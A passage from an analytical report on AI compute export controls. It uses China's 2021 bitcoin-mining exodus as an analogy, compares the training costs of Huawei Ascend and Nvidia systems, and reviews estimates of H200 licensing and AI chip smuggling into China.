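| June 2021 | 34% | 22% |
| July 2021 | 0% | 35% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35% |
| September 2021 | 22% | 28% |
| January 2022 | 21% | 38% |

Kazakhstan's share of bitcoin mining rose from 8.2% in April to 18.1% in August (Rauchs, 2021, *Geographic shift*). China's share had peaked at 75.5% in September 2019, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*, so well over a third of its fall from that peak came before the ban.

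World hashrate fell by 38% during June, roughly China's share before the crackdown, and reached a low of 57 EH/s on June 27. It then rose by 20% over July and August. *The Great Mining Migration* (2021) reports that it was still about 15% below its peak in mid-October. On December 21 it reached 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s. The industry as a whole therefore took about six months to replace the lost capacity, partly with new equipment. The Cambridge figures don't include moving or hosting costs, so they can be used to estimate the response time but not the cost premium.

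Miners outside China profited immediately. The network pays out about the same number of bitcoins however many machines are running, because it adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle roughly every two weeks. The Block's *How China's crackdown has shaken up the bitcoin mining pool market share* reports that Marathon, an American company, mined 265 bitcoins in June and 442 in July with almost the same capacity. AI has no such mechanism, so when one developer loses its chips, other developers' chips do not start to produce more.

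### How Cambridge located the machines

Most miners join a pool, which combines the work of many machines and divides the reward. Four pools gave Cambridge the locations of their miners, inferred from internet addresses, and Cambridge applied the resulting shares to the world total. The Block's *Latest data shows the US now leads with 35% of Bitcoin’s hash* puts these pools at around 44% of the network in October 2021, so the estimates assume that the other 56% had a similar geographic distribution.

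An internet address can give the wrong location for a miner who connects through a server in another country. In August 2021, Ireland and Germany together had more than 9% of recorded mining, although Rauchs found little or no evidence of growing activity in either. The distortion is normally modest because a distant connection slows miners down and loses them some income, but a ban gives them a reason to accept that loss. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance considers it likely that a significant share of Chinese miners continued in secret during July and August while appearing to be abroad.

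China's recorded capacity rose from zero in August to 30 EH/s in September, too fast for anyone to have found or built that many sites. CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) suggests a simpler explanation: miners hid their location while the crackdown looked serious and stopped bothering when it no longer did. The American numbers fit this account. Recorded American capacity fell from 43 to 38 EH/s over the same month, while the world total, calculated by dividing each country's hashrate by its share, rose from about 121 to 137 EH/s. Some of the machines recorded as American in August were probably in China.

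This greatly affects the leakage rate. Capacity recorded outside China rose from about 90 EH/s in May to 121 in August, while China's fell from 71 to zero. If neither figure would have changed without the ban, 43% of the suppressed mining leaked abroad. But capacity outside China had grown by about 5 EH/s a month earlier in the year, and allowing for that trend reduces the leakage rate to 22%. If the machines that reappeared in September had been running in China all along, capacity elsewhere was still about 90 EH/s in August and almost nothing had leaked by then.

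That last assumption is extreme, because some miners clearly moved. BitRiver, a Russian hosting company, told The Block that it had signed contracts with Chinese customers for more than 100 megawatts over the summer. By January 2022, capacity outside China was about 58 EH/s higher than in May, nearly twice the recorded decline in China. Much of that increase must have been ordinary growth. The country data end that month, so they don't show how much mining eventually remained in China.

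### Why an AI cluster is harder to move

AI regulators should expect the same problem with records. Companies have the strongest reason to conceal their location just after a rule takes effect, when a regulator most wants to know whether the rule is working. The world total for bitcoin mining was the more reliable number in 2021 because it could be estimated from how fast the network solved puzzles, wherever the machines were, but AI training produces no such public signal.

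Kazakhstan's experience with bitcoin mining probably applies to AI computing as well. Its mining capacity peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021, before repeated power cuts and a week without internet forced miners to suspend work. The government then raised taxes on mining and began acting against unregistered operations. A country that receives displaced computing can run short of electricity or become less willing to host it within months, which limits how much computing can move there.

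The speed of the recovery is a poor guide to how quickly AI training could relocate. Chinese miners were used to moving, since many changed regions with the seasons to follow cheap renewable power, and they could ship their machines in containers. Each machine works alone and needs little more than electricity and a modest internet connection. If a mining site shuts down for a day, its owner loses a day's income, but the rest of the network keeps running. In a large training run, by contrast, the chips need fast links to each other, and when some stop, the others have to wait. The developer can restart from a saved copy of the model, but only once it has a working cluster again. A new site therefore needs networking and cooling as well as power before it is much use, and six months is closer to the minimum time for moving a frontier cluster than to the typical time.

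An AI training cluster would also be harder to hide at home than a bitcoin mine. According to Cambridge, China's underground miners relied on small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid. A miner can split 50 megawatts among a hundred such sites without losing output, but a developer that split up 36,000 H100s this way would have trouble using them for a single training run.

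## Engineering estimates of training on weaker chips

A developer that can no longer import the best chips may choose to stay in its own country and train on weaker ones. Weaker chips have a lower peak speed p in the compute identity, so to reach the same total compute the developer has to raise the number of chips N or the running time T. More chips also draw more power and need more links between them. The best-documented attempt is by Huawei, the Chinese electronics company.

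### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72

Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is common in training, while Nvidia's B200 performs 2,500 trillion. Huawei compensates by linking 384 of its chips into one system, the CloudMatrix 384, which fills 16 racks. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 holds 72 B200s in a single rack. The figures below come from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware) reproduces them. One petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second.

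| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |
| Watts per trillion operations per second | 0.81 | 1.87 | 2.3 |

SemiAnalysis's own article is slightly less favorable to Huawei. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate that the system uses 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's rack and 2.5 times as much per operation. Both sets of numbers are one firm's estimates, and the speeds are peak rates, so they don't show how fast the systems train a real model.

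Memory does not appear to be the weak point, since the Huawei system has about 28% more memory bandwidth per operation than Nvidia's rack. If utilization turns out lower on Huawei's chips, the more likely causes are immature software and faults in a network with far more parts.

### One training run on both systems

To finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), a cluster has to sustain 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A run of that size is in the range of the largest runs of 2025. At 40% utilization, the cluster needs a peak speed of about 145,000 petaFLOP/s. That takes roughly 800 Nvidia racks at 180 petaFLOP/s each, or roughly 480 Huawei systems at 300 petaFLOP/s each.

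The table repeats the calculation for a run of 200 days and for a utilization of 30%. The lower utilization is an assumption about how much worse the Huawei system might perform. The calculation uses an electricity price of $56 per megawatt-hour, which Tom's Hardware gives for some regions of China in 2025.

| System | Days | Utilization | Racks or systems | Chips | Power | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
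| Nvidia | 100 | 40% | 800 | 58,000 | 117 MW | $16 million |
| Huawei | 100 | 40% | 480 | 185,000 | 270 MW | $36 million |
| Nvidia | 200 | 40% | 400 | 29,000 | 58 MW | $16 million |
| Huawei | 200 | 40% | 240 | 93,000 | 135 MW | $36 million |
| Huawei | 100 | 30% | 640 | 247,000 | 359 MW | $48 million |
| Huawei | 200 | 30% | 320 | 123,000 | 180 MW | $48 million |

At equal utilization, Huawei's system adds about $21 million to the electricity bill. Doubling the length of the run halves the size of the cluster needed but doesn't change the bill, because the number of operations stays the same. With the ratio that Patel and colleagues give, the added cost would be $23 million. At $90.70 per megawatt-hour, the average Chinese price in 2022, it would be $33 million. Cooling would add about 8% to each of these figures.

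The extra electricity costs less than 1% as much as the chips. A 910C board sold for more than 110,000 yuan (about $16,400) in September 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by Mint, *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. At that price, 185,000 boards cost about $3 billion.

These prices also allow a rough estimate of the cost premium for training on Huawei's chips. *Huawei-Aktie* (2026), a German market report that relays Bloomberg, implies a price of about $37,300 for Nvidia's B200. If the developer writes off either chip over four years, a 100-day run uses up 7% of its value. Chips and electricity then come to about $164 million for the Nvidia run and $244 million for the Huawei run, or 1.5 times as much. If Huawei's system reaches only 30% utilization, its run costs twice as much as Nvidia's. Both comparisons leave out networks, buildings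 and the time engineers spend adapting their software. A Chinese developer also cannot lawfully buy the B200, because Washington bans exports of the chip to China.

Power is a minor constraint in China because the country has so much of it. Patel and colleagues report that China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has, and they conclude that the country is short of chips.

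A developer with a 50-megawatt grid connection could finish the run in 233 days on Nvidia's racks, within the nine months or so that a run can usefully last, but would need 539 days on Huawei's systems.

### Huawei's newer chips

Huawei has scheduled its next training chip, the Ascend 950DT, for the last quarter of 2026. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists a cabinet of 64 of these chips at 31.1 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits and 58.8 at 8 bits, with a power draw of about 100 kilowatts. Each chip performs about 490 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 780 trillion for the older 910C. The cabinet uses about four times as much energy per operation as Nvidia's GB200 rack.

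The new chip instead offers an 8-bit mode, faster memory and 2.5 times the link speed. Many developers can do part of their training in 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process. The example training run would need 298,000 of the new chips and 465 megawatts if done entirely at 16 bits, or 157,000 chips and 246 megawatts if done entirely at 8 bits. Nvidia's chips also run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the 8-bit mode does not close the gap with them.

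The 950DT costs about as much as a B200 but has a fifth of its 16-bit speed, so its premium is about 5, counting only the chip, compared with the 1.5 calculated for the 910C. The lower figure probably applies to a stock of chips that Huawei can't easily replace, since Patel and colleagues found that most 910Cs contained processor dies made in Taiwan.

Huawei's own claims imply that each chip in its full Atlas 950 system would contribute about 20% less training speed than each chip in its older 384-chip system. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of the company's chairmen, promised that the new system would train models 17 times as fast as the older one, but it has 8,192 chips, or 21 times as many.

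Some of the hardware is also smaller than promised. Xu announced 144 gigabytes of memory per chip, but Huawei's specifications list 96. The specifications give 1,024 chips as the largest configuration, though Huawei exhibited the 8,192-chip design in Shanghai in July 2026.

The full design fills 160 cabinets, which Peddie, in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super*, compares with five for an Nvidia installation that is slightly faster at 4-bit precision. Xu expects Huawei to double the speed of its chips every year, with the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. If Huawei keeps to that schedule, a given training run would need half as many chips each year, but the same might be true for Nvidia's customers.

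### Links and failures

Within one Nvidia rack, the chips exchange data over copper cables, which are cheap and reliable but work only over short distances. Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects chips across 16 racks, so it uses optical links. Each system contains 6,912 transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back, and the training run in the worked example would need about 3.3 million of them. Nvidia designed a comparable optical system with 256 H100s in 2022. It never went into production because, according to Patel and colleagues, it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

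Xu acknowledged that existing links between cabinets had about a fifth of the bandwidth the new systems required, and that optical cables were not reliable enough over long distances. Huawei claims to have solved both problems and to have made its optical links 100 times more reliable. Confirming this would require independent measurements, ideally from a customer that had kept one very large job running for months.

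Reliability matters because, in an ordinary training run, one failure can stop the whole cluster. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chip and its links together fail once every five years on average, and that each failure sets the cluster back five minutes, including time spent repeating work. A cluster of 58,000 chips would then have a failure every 45 minutes and lose about 10% of its time, while one of 185,000 chips would have a failure every 14 minutes and lose 26%. To finish on schedule, the developer would have to add chips, which would bring more failures.

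A longer run with fewer chips loses less to failures. If the developer halves the Huawei cluster and takes 200 days, failures come every 28 minutes and the loss falls to 15%. The total number of failures hardly changes, since it depends on chips multiplied by days. Failures therefore limit the size of a cluster more than the length of a run, provided the developer regularly saves copies of the model.

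### How long a run can last

Obsolescence limits how long a training run can usefully last. Epoch AI puts the limit at 8.6 months, or about 11 months for a developer that expects no better chips. Extending the worked run to 8.6 months would reduce the Huawei cluster to about 71,000 chips and 103 megawatts. At 11 months, it would need 55,000 chips and 80 megawatts, which is slightly fewer chips and about a third less power than the Nvidia cluster uses in 100 days. A developer with that much time could therefore fully offset the slower chips without buying a larger number of them.

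But the model would arrive almost eight months later. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a competitor that started its own run at the end of those eight months could get about twice as much out of the same compute. Lengthening the run also saves fewer chips for a developer whose runs are already long. If the Nvidia run would have taken six months, the developer would still need 1.7 times as many Huawei chips to finish in 11 months.

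The 11-month figure may not hold if Huawei doubles the speed of its chips every year, as its roadmap projects. Chinese developers would then have a reason to wait for the next chip, and the optimal training run would be shorter. Developers training in 16-bit, however, have little reason to wait for the 950DT.

### Chinese chip output and the memory shortage

A training run on 185,000 chips requires a manufacturer that can supply them. Huawei launched the 384-chip system in March 2025, 29 months after the first American chip rule. By September, Xu reported, it had deployed more than 300 of these systems to over 20 customers. The total was still below the 480 systems in the worked run, and it was split among those customers. Reaching even this volume therefore took nearly three years from the first rule, although Huawei was already selling an AI chip in 2019.

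Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese article that relays the Wall Street Journal. About 750,000 of those were to be Ascend 950 series chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives the 750,000 figure for the 950PR alone, a version designed mainly for running finished models.

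The worked run would use about 12% of that year's planned shipments. Counting all of them gives a rough ceiling on training capacity, since many of the chips will serve customers and never train anything. If the other 750,000 chips were all 910Cs, the full year's shipments would have a combined peak 16-bit speed of 950,000 petaFLOP/s, enough for six or seven such runs at once. If they were all 910Bs, which have half as many processor dies, the total would be enough for four or five. The range is about 660,000 to 960,000 H100-equivalents, counted at 16 bits because the older Huawei chips lack an 8-bit floating-point mode.

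Two shortages limit output, the first of which is in processor dies. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, lacks the most advanced lithography machines and gets fewer good dies from each wafer than its Taiwanese competitor, TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimated that TSMC had supplied 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million Ascend 910Cs over 2024 and 2025. Huawei had obtained them through another company despite American sanctions. The US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others uncovered the arrangement when they examined Ascend chips and found TSMC dies in every one.

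Estimates of China's capacity for advanced chips in 2025 range from about 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, partly because they count different generations of technology as advanced. Tom's Hardware reports a goal of 100,000 wafers a month for the two most advanced generations within about two years, and 500,000 by 2030. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that low production would be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028, and that this constraint would probably ease considerably within five years.

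The other shortage is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, before the United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. Making all 1.05 million 910Cs would use 8.4 million stacks, leaving enough for at most another 575,000 chips. The stockpile was therefore likely to run low during 2026.

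Prices that year fit this estimate. Mint reports that Chinese chipmakers were paying several times the foreign price for HBM on the grey market. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20–50% in two months, and the price of the older 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan in January to more than 110,000 in September. The export rule only partly explains these prices, because HBM was scarce worldwide.

Chinese memory makers have been slower to fill the gap than some analysts expected. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues thought CXMT, China's leading maker of this type of memory, was about a year from producing HBM in reasonable volume. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was doing so nineteen months later. Huawei was shipping chips with its own brand of HBM but had not named the manufacturer. The ceiling on domestic chips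 thus depends heavily on a component that the original 2022 rule did not cover.

### Licensed sales of the H200

Since January 2026, Chinese developers have also had a lawful way, in principle, to buy a better chip than Huawei's. The Bureau of Industry and Security now reviews chip exports to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. At 16 bits, that TPP corresponds to about 1,300 trillion operations per second, which is 1.7 times the speed of a 910C and roughly half that of a B200. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits.

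The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay American orders or exceed half of what it ships to American customers, so the limit depends on American demand for an aging product. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. The bureau still refuses by default to license exports to Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese developer could get a license for its data center in Beijing but probably not for one in Malaysia.

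In the event, Beijing did more than Washington to keep the chips out. The table compares the successive figures.

| Date | H200s | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 40,000–80,000 | Deliveries Nvidia planned by mid-February 2026 |
| July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 | Total that Beijing might approve |
| Autumn 2026 | about 10,000 each | Chips that several large internet companies had received |
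| November 2026 | about 600,000 | Chips in Hong Kong awaiting entry |

The December plan comes from The Tech Portal's *Nvidia gears up to resume AI chip sales to China from 2026* (2025), which relays Reuters and notes that the plan depended on Chinese approval. The other figures come from another Reuters report, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, and are mostly from unnamed sources. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers by then. Even if each had received 10,000 chips, only about 100,000 would have entered China, most of them months later than Nvidia had planned.

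An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the stock in Hong Kong equals about 600,000 H100s. That is comparable to the total computing power of the chips Huawei planned to ship in 2026, and enough to complete about four of the worked runs in 100 days. A company with 10,000 H200s could complete only about 7% of one run in that time. Beijing was holding back the Hong Kong stock to reduce dependence on American technology, while Chinese developers were short of compute.

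Nvidia stopped selling licensed chips of the H200's generation in November, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The company gave no reason. It had earned $2.4 billion from these chips, about 2% of its revenue, in the quarter that ended on October 25. That sum covers other chips besides the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). It is also hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong estimate of 600,000 chips, which would mean $4,000 per chip, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales in other quarters or had not yet sold the chips, or the estimate is too high.

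Chinese companies have meanwhile turned to weaker Nvidia chips that comply with American rules and need no license. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. That is almost three times the revenue Huawei expected from all its AI chips in 2026. Many of the cards may be for running models rather than training them, and the orders may not all be filled. Still, their size suggests that these weaker Nvidia chips may well be the largest lawful substitute for the banned ones.

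### What Chinese developers train on

Most Chinese developers do not seem to be training their best models on weaker chips, as they would be by now if those chips were a cheap substitute. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written after an AI conference in Shanghai, reports that frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, which developers access through partners abroad. People who work with Huawei's chips described them as about two generations behind, and one called them "less than H100."

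The evidence for individual models is uneven. Triolo writes that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. This is the clearest case of training on domestic chips, but "a version" could mean the full model or a smaller variant. Without the number of chips and the length of the run, nobody can calculate the utilization or the cost.

DeepSeek's V4 is weaker evidence of training on Huawei's chips than it may appear. Huawei confirmed that its Ascend systems could run the model on the day of its release in April 2026, and DeepSeek had given Huawei's engineers early access to optimize it. But running a finished model is much less demanding than training it, because the work divides into many small jobs. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek's own infrastructure runs on Ascend chips, but does not distinguish training the models from running them.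 At the Shanghai conference, several Chinese chipmakers also advertised their clusters as "ready" for leading models, but this does not show what hardware those models had been trained on.

Business Standard reports a contrary claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Triolo also mentions an allegation that Moonshot used such chips in Southeast Asia. Neither claim is verified, and developers would have good reason not to disclose using smuggled chips. If DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips and serves it on Huawei's, DePue's claim and the account of the release could both be true.

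People in the industry disagree about how serious the remaining obstacle is. Liang told investors that the hardware and software of Chinese AI chips were fine and that there were just too few chips. If he is right, the 40% rows in the table are realistic and the problem should shrink as factories expand. Graylin found that adapting models to domestic chips takes a lot of engineering time, which would mean lower utilization or a longer wait before training can start. Liang was speaking to investors in a company that depends on official goodwill, so he had some reason to describe the chips favorably. But his company is also preparing to train its own models on them.

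According to Business Standard, DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027. *Huawei-Aktie* reports that the company intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, that many chips would complete the worked run in almost exactly 100 days, using about 250 megawatts. They would cost about $6 billion at the September price. Triolo expected independent developers with dependable access to Nvidia chips to switch more slowly. They would start with smaller jobs and move their main training runs only when the new system had shown steady utilization or their foreign supply had become too risky. The November 2026 US rule on remote access makes that supply riskier, so it may push some of them to train on Huawei's chips sooner than they would have chosen.

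## Indictments, trade records and market reports on smuggled chips

A Chinese developer that doesn't want to train on weaker chips can try to buy the banned ones. Nobody publishes figures on this trade, so researchers estimate it from the parts that become public. They can count smuggled chips where they leave the legitimate supply chain outside China or where they reach buyers inside the country, and in principle the two counts should agree.

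Epoch AI made both counts in April 2026 and combined them. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China unlawfully by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute, or roughly what the American developer xAI owned at the time. The interval comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total.

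### Cases of diverted chips

For the first count, Epoch AI listed cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had been diverted or gone missing. It left out attempts known to have failed. The twelve cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of the H100-equivalents, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (141,000) and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000). The remaining ten cases each involve between six and 10,000 chips.

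Epoch AI then reduced the total, because allegations can be false and diverted chips may never arrive. It assumed that 50% to 100% of the Supermicro servers and 0% to 100% of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. It also applied a discount, with a median of 20%, for inaccurate reporting. At the midpoints of these ranges, the total for the twelve cases falls to about 153,000 H100-equivalents.

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has become public. Epoch AI's median estimate of this rate is 25%, based partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers smuggling easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. It gives the 90% range as 10–80% in the text but 10–60% in a note. The table shows how much the total depends on the detection rate, using the midpoint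 figure of 153,000.

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total through 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

This simple division comes fairly close to Epoch AI's full simulation of the diversion side, which has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The discrepancy between 60% and 80% hardly affects the median but changes the low end by about a third.

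Dividing by 25% also multiplies every error in the list by four. The simple estimate rises to about 790,000 H100-equivalents if all of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China and falls to about 435,000 if none did. That difference of 355,000 depends on one unresolved investigation and is larger than all the documented cases combined.

A detection rate of 25% means that for every chip in the known cases, three more went unnoticed. Smuggling that many chips would take the equivalent of three more Supermicro cases and three more Megaspeeds, or a very large number of small dealers. Very large schemes are probably easier to discover than small ones, so the true rate may be higher. But investigations take years, and some large schemes from 2025 may not be public yet.

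### Sellers inside China

The second count multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Sellers are easier to find than smugglers because they need customers and resale is legal in China. Epoch AI relies on two newspaper investigations from the summer of 2024. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

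From this, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. Each sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher limit during the months when the United States restricted the H20. It also assumes about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, while end users arrange the rest themselves. As a rough example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips a year, and dividing by 0.82 gives about 146,000 smuggled chips in total. The simulation produces higher totals because a few very large sellers can raise the total substantially. Its median for both years together is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

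Epoch AI combined the two counts by averaging their random draws, giving the diversion count more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. Averaging narrowed the interval and put its low end at 290,000, higher than the low end of either count. That is justified only if the two methods make independent errors, but they rely partly on the same cases and the same few newspapers. The diversion count's wider range is the more cautious choice.

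### Other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the 2024 trade in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its median estimate is 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated two kinds of supply, small purchases from resellers and large orders by cloud companies outside China. As a check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock sellers claimed to have implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

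*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses the CNAS figure of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and adds a simulation for 2025. The table compares the results in H100-equivalents. The 2024 figure in the ChinaTalk column assumes that each chip was equivalent to one H100.

| | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
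| 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% interval for the total | 194,000–1.3 million | 294,000–1.6 million |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI also modeled its count of sellers on the CNAS work. Most of the difference between the 2025 estimates comes from the assumed mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of that year's chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of older chips.

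Both estimates are sensitive to single events. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public.

### Customs and purchasing records

Trade statistics can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. The exporting and importing countries each record a shipment, so a large gap between their records suggests that someone declared the goods differently on each side. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a September 2026 comparison in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI regards the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

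At the average value of the servers in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion corresponds to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate, for shipments through one country. Some of these chips may also be in the known cases, so adding them to the 282,000 could count them twice.

The gap could also have innocent causes. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries often record where they were sent, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through a third country can appear in only one of the two records. Customs codes are also too broad to identify AI chips. According to a Tom's Hardware article on the rapid growth of computer exports from Taiwan to Malaysia, the codes don't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. A server in the statistics may not contain a controlled chip, and chips that nobody declared as servers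 in either country don't appear in the gap.

Records of individual shipments are much more specific but cover very little of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so its total is a very low floor.

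Chinese purchasing records are the best evidence of who uses the chips. C4ADS found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions had ties to the government and the defense industry. The records contain little about AI companies, which don't have to publish their purchases.

Nvidia's sales figures are of limited help in tracing chips because they depend on the buyer's address. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* describes Chinese-owned American buyers, some of which leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's filings count the original sales as American. Such sales aren't necessarily unlawful, and where the chips end up is often unknown.

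### What buyers pay

Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The published evidence is mainly three large orders that journalists described. The table divides the reported totals by the number of chips, each about as fast as an H100.

| Order | Original price per chip | Resale price per chip | Cost premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 chips | $25,000 | $51,500 | 2.1 |
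| 4,800 chips | $37,500 | $47,900 | 1.3 |
| 2,400 chips | not reported | $50,000 | unknown |

The three resale prices are nearly identical, but the premiums differ because the original prices do. One original price may cover the chip alone and the other a complete server, or the two orders may have involved different models. If the right comparison is with a complete server at $37,500 per chip, buyers paid about a third extra. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million on three reported cases. If these are the same three orders, buyers paid $453 million for goods that had cost $313 million, or about 1.45 times the original cost.

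A premium of 1.3 to 2 is therefore reasonable for the H100 generation. It is close to the 1.5 to 2 calculated earlier for a training run on Huawei's 910C, as one would expect if smugglers charge about as much as the buyer's next best option costs. But the two figures come from different years, and no published price series shows whether the premium rises when Washington tightens its rules.

However, a September 2024 Financial Times article, cited by CNAS, found that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Older chips that China had imported legally and cloud companies renting at a loss could explain some of the difference. The lower prices still suggest that the shortage was not severe for every buyer at that time.

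The purchase price also leaves out the cost of breakdowns. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. If a smuggled chip cost 1.5 times the normal price and lasted three years instead of four, each year of use would cost twice as much as normal, not counting downtime.

### How quickly the trade grew

Smuggling developed slowly while Chinese buyers could still lawfully import the A800 and H800, and an earlier CNAS study from late 2023 suggested that volumes were still fairly low. The second chip rule ended those lawful imports in October 2023. The alleged Supermicro scheme began around the same month, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. By the following summer, reporters could find 70 to 100 sellers. The first known activity thus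 followed the second rule almost immediately, and an established market took at most nine or ten months to form.

New chips reached the market even faster, since sellers and buyers already knew each other. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in quantity at the very end of 2024. Prosecutors date the first alleged diversions of the B200, a Blackwell chip that was never legal to sell in China, to April 2025, about four months later. By July, about seven months after shipments began, the Financial Times described it as the most sought-after and widely available model in China.

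The H20 restriction of April 2025 is the closest thing to a test of how the market responds to a new rule. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips in China between April and July, almost $400 million of it through one seller. Epoch AI converts the total to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. China's legal H20 imports had averaged about the same amount of computing power per quarter over five quarters, so the reported black-market sales were roughly enough to replace the lost H20s.

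The restriction may not have caused these sales, because smugglers were already supplying the market and the new Blackwell chips would have attracted buyers anyway. The B200 is also a much better training chip than the H20, which developers mostly used to run finished models. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted the restriction in July, which is better evidence of a causal effect. Epoch AI could not tell whether demand recovered after China itself blocked H20 imports.

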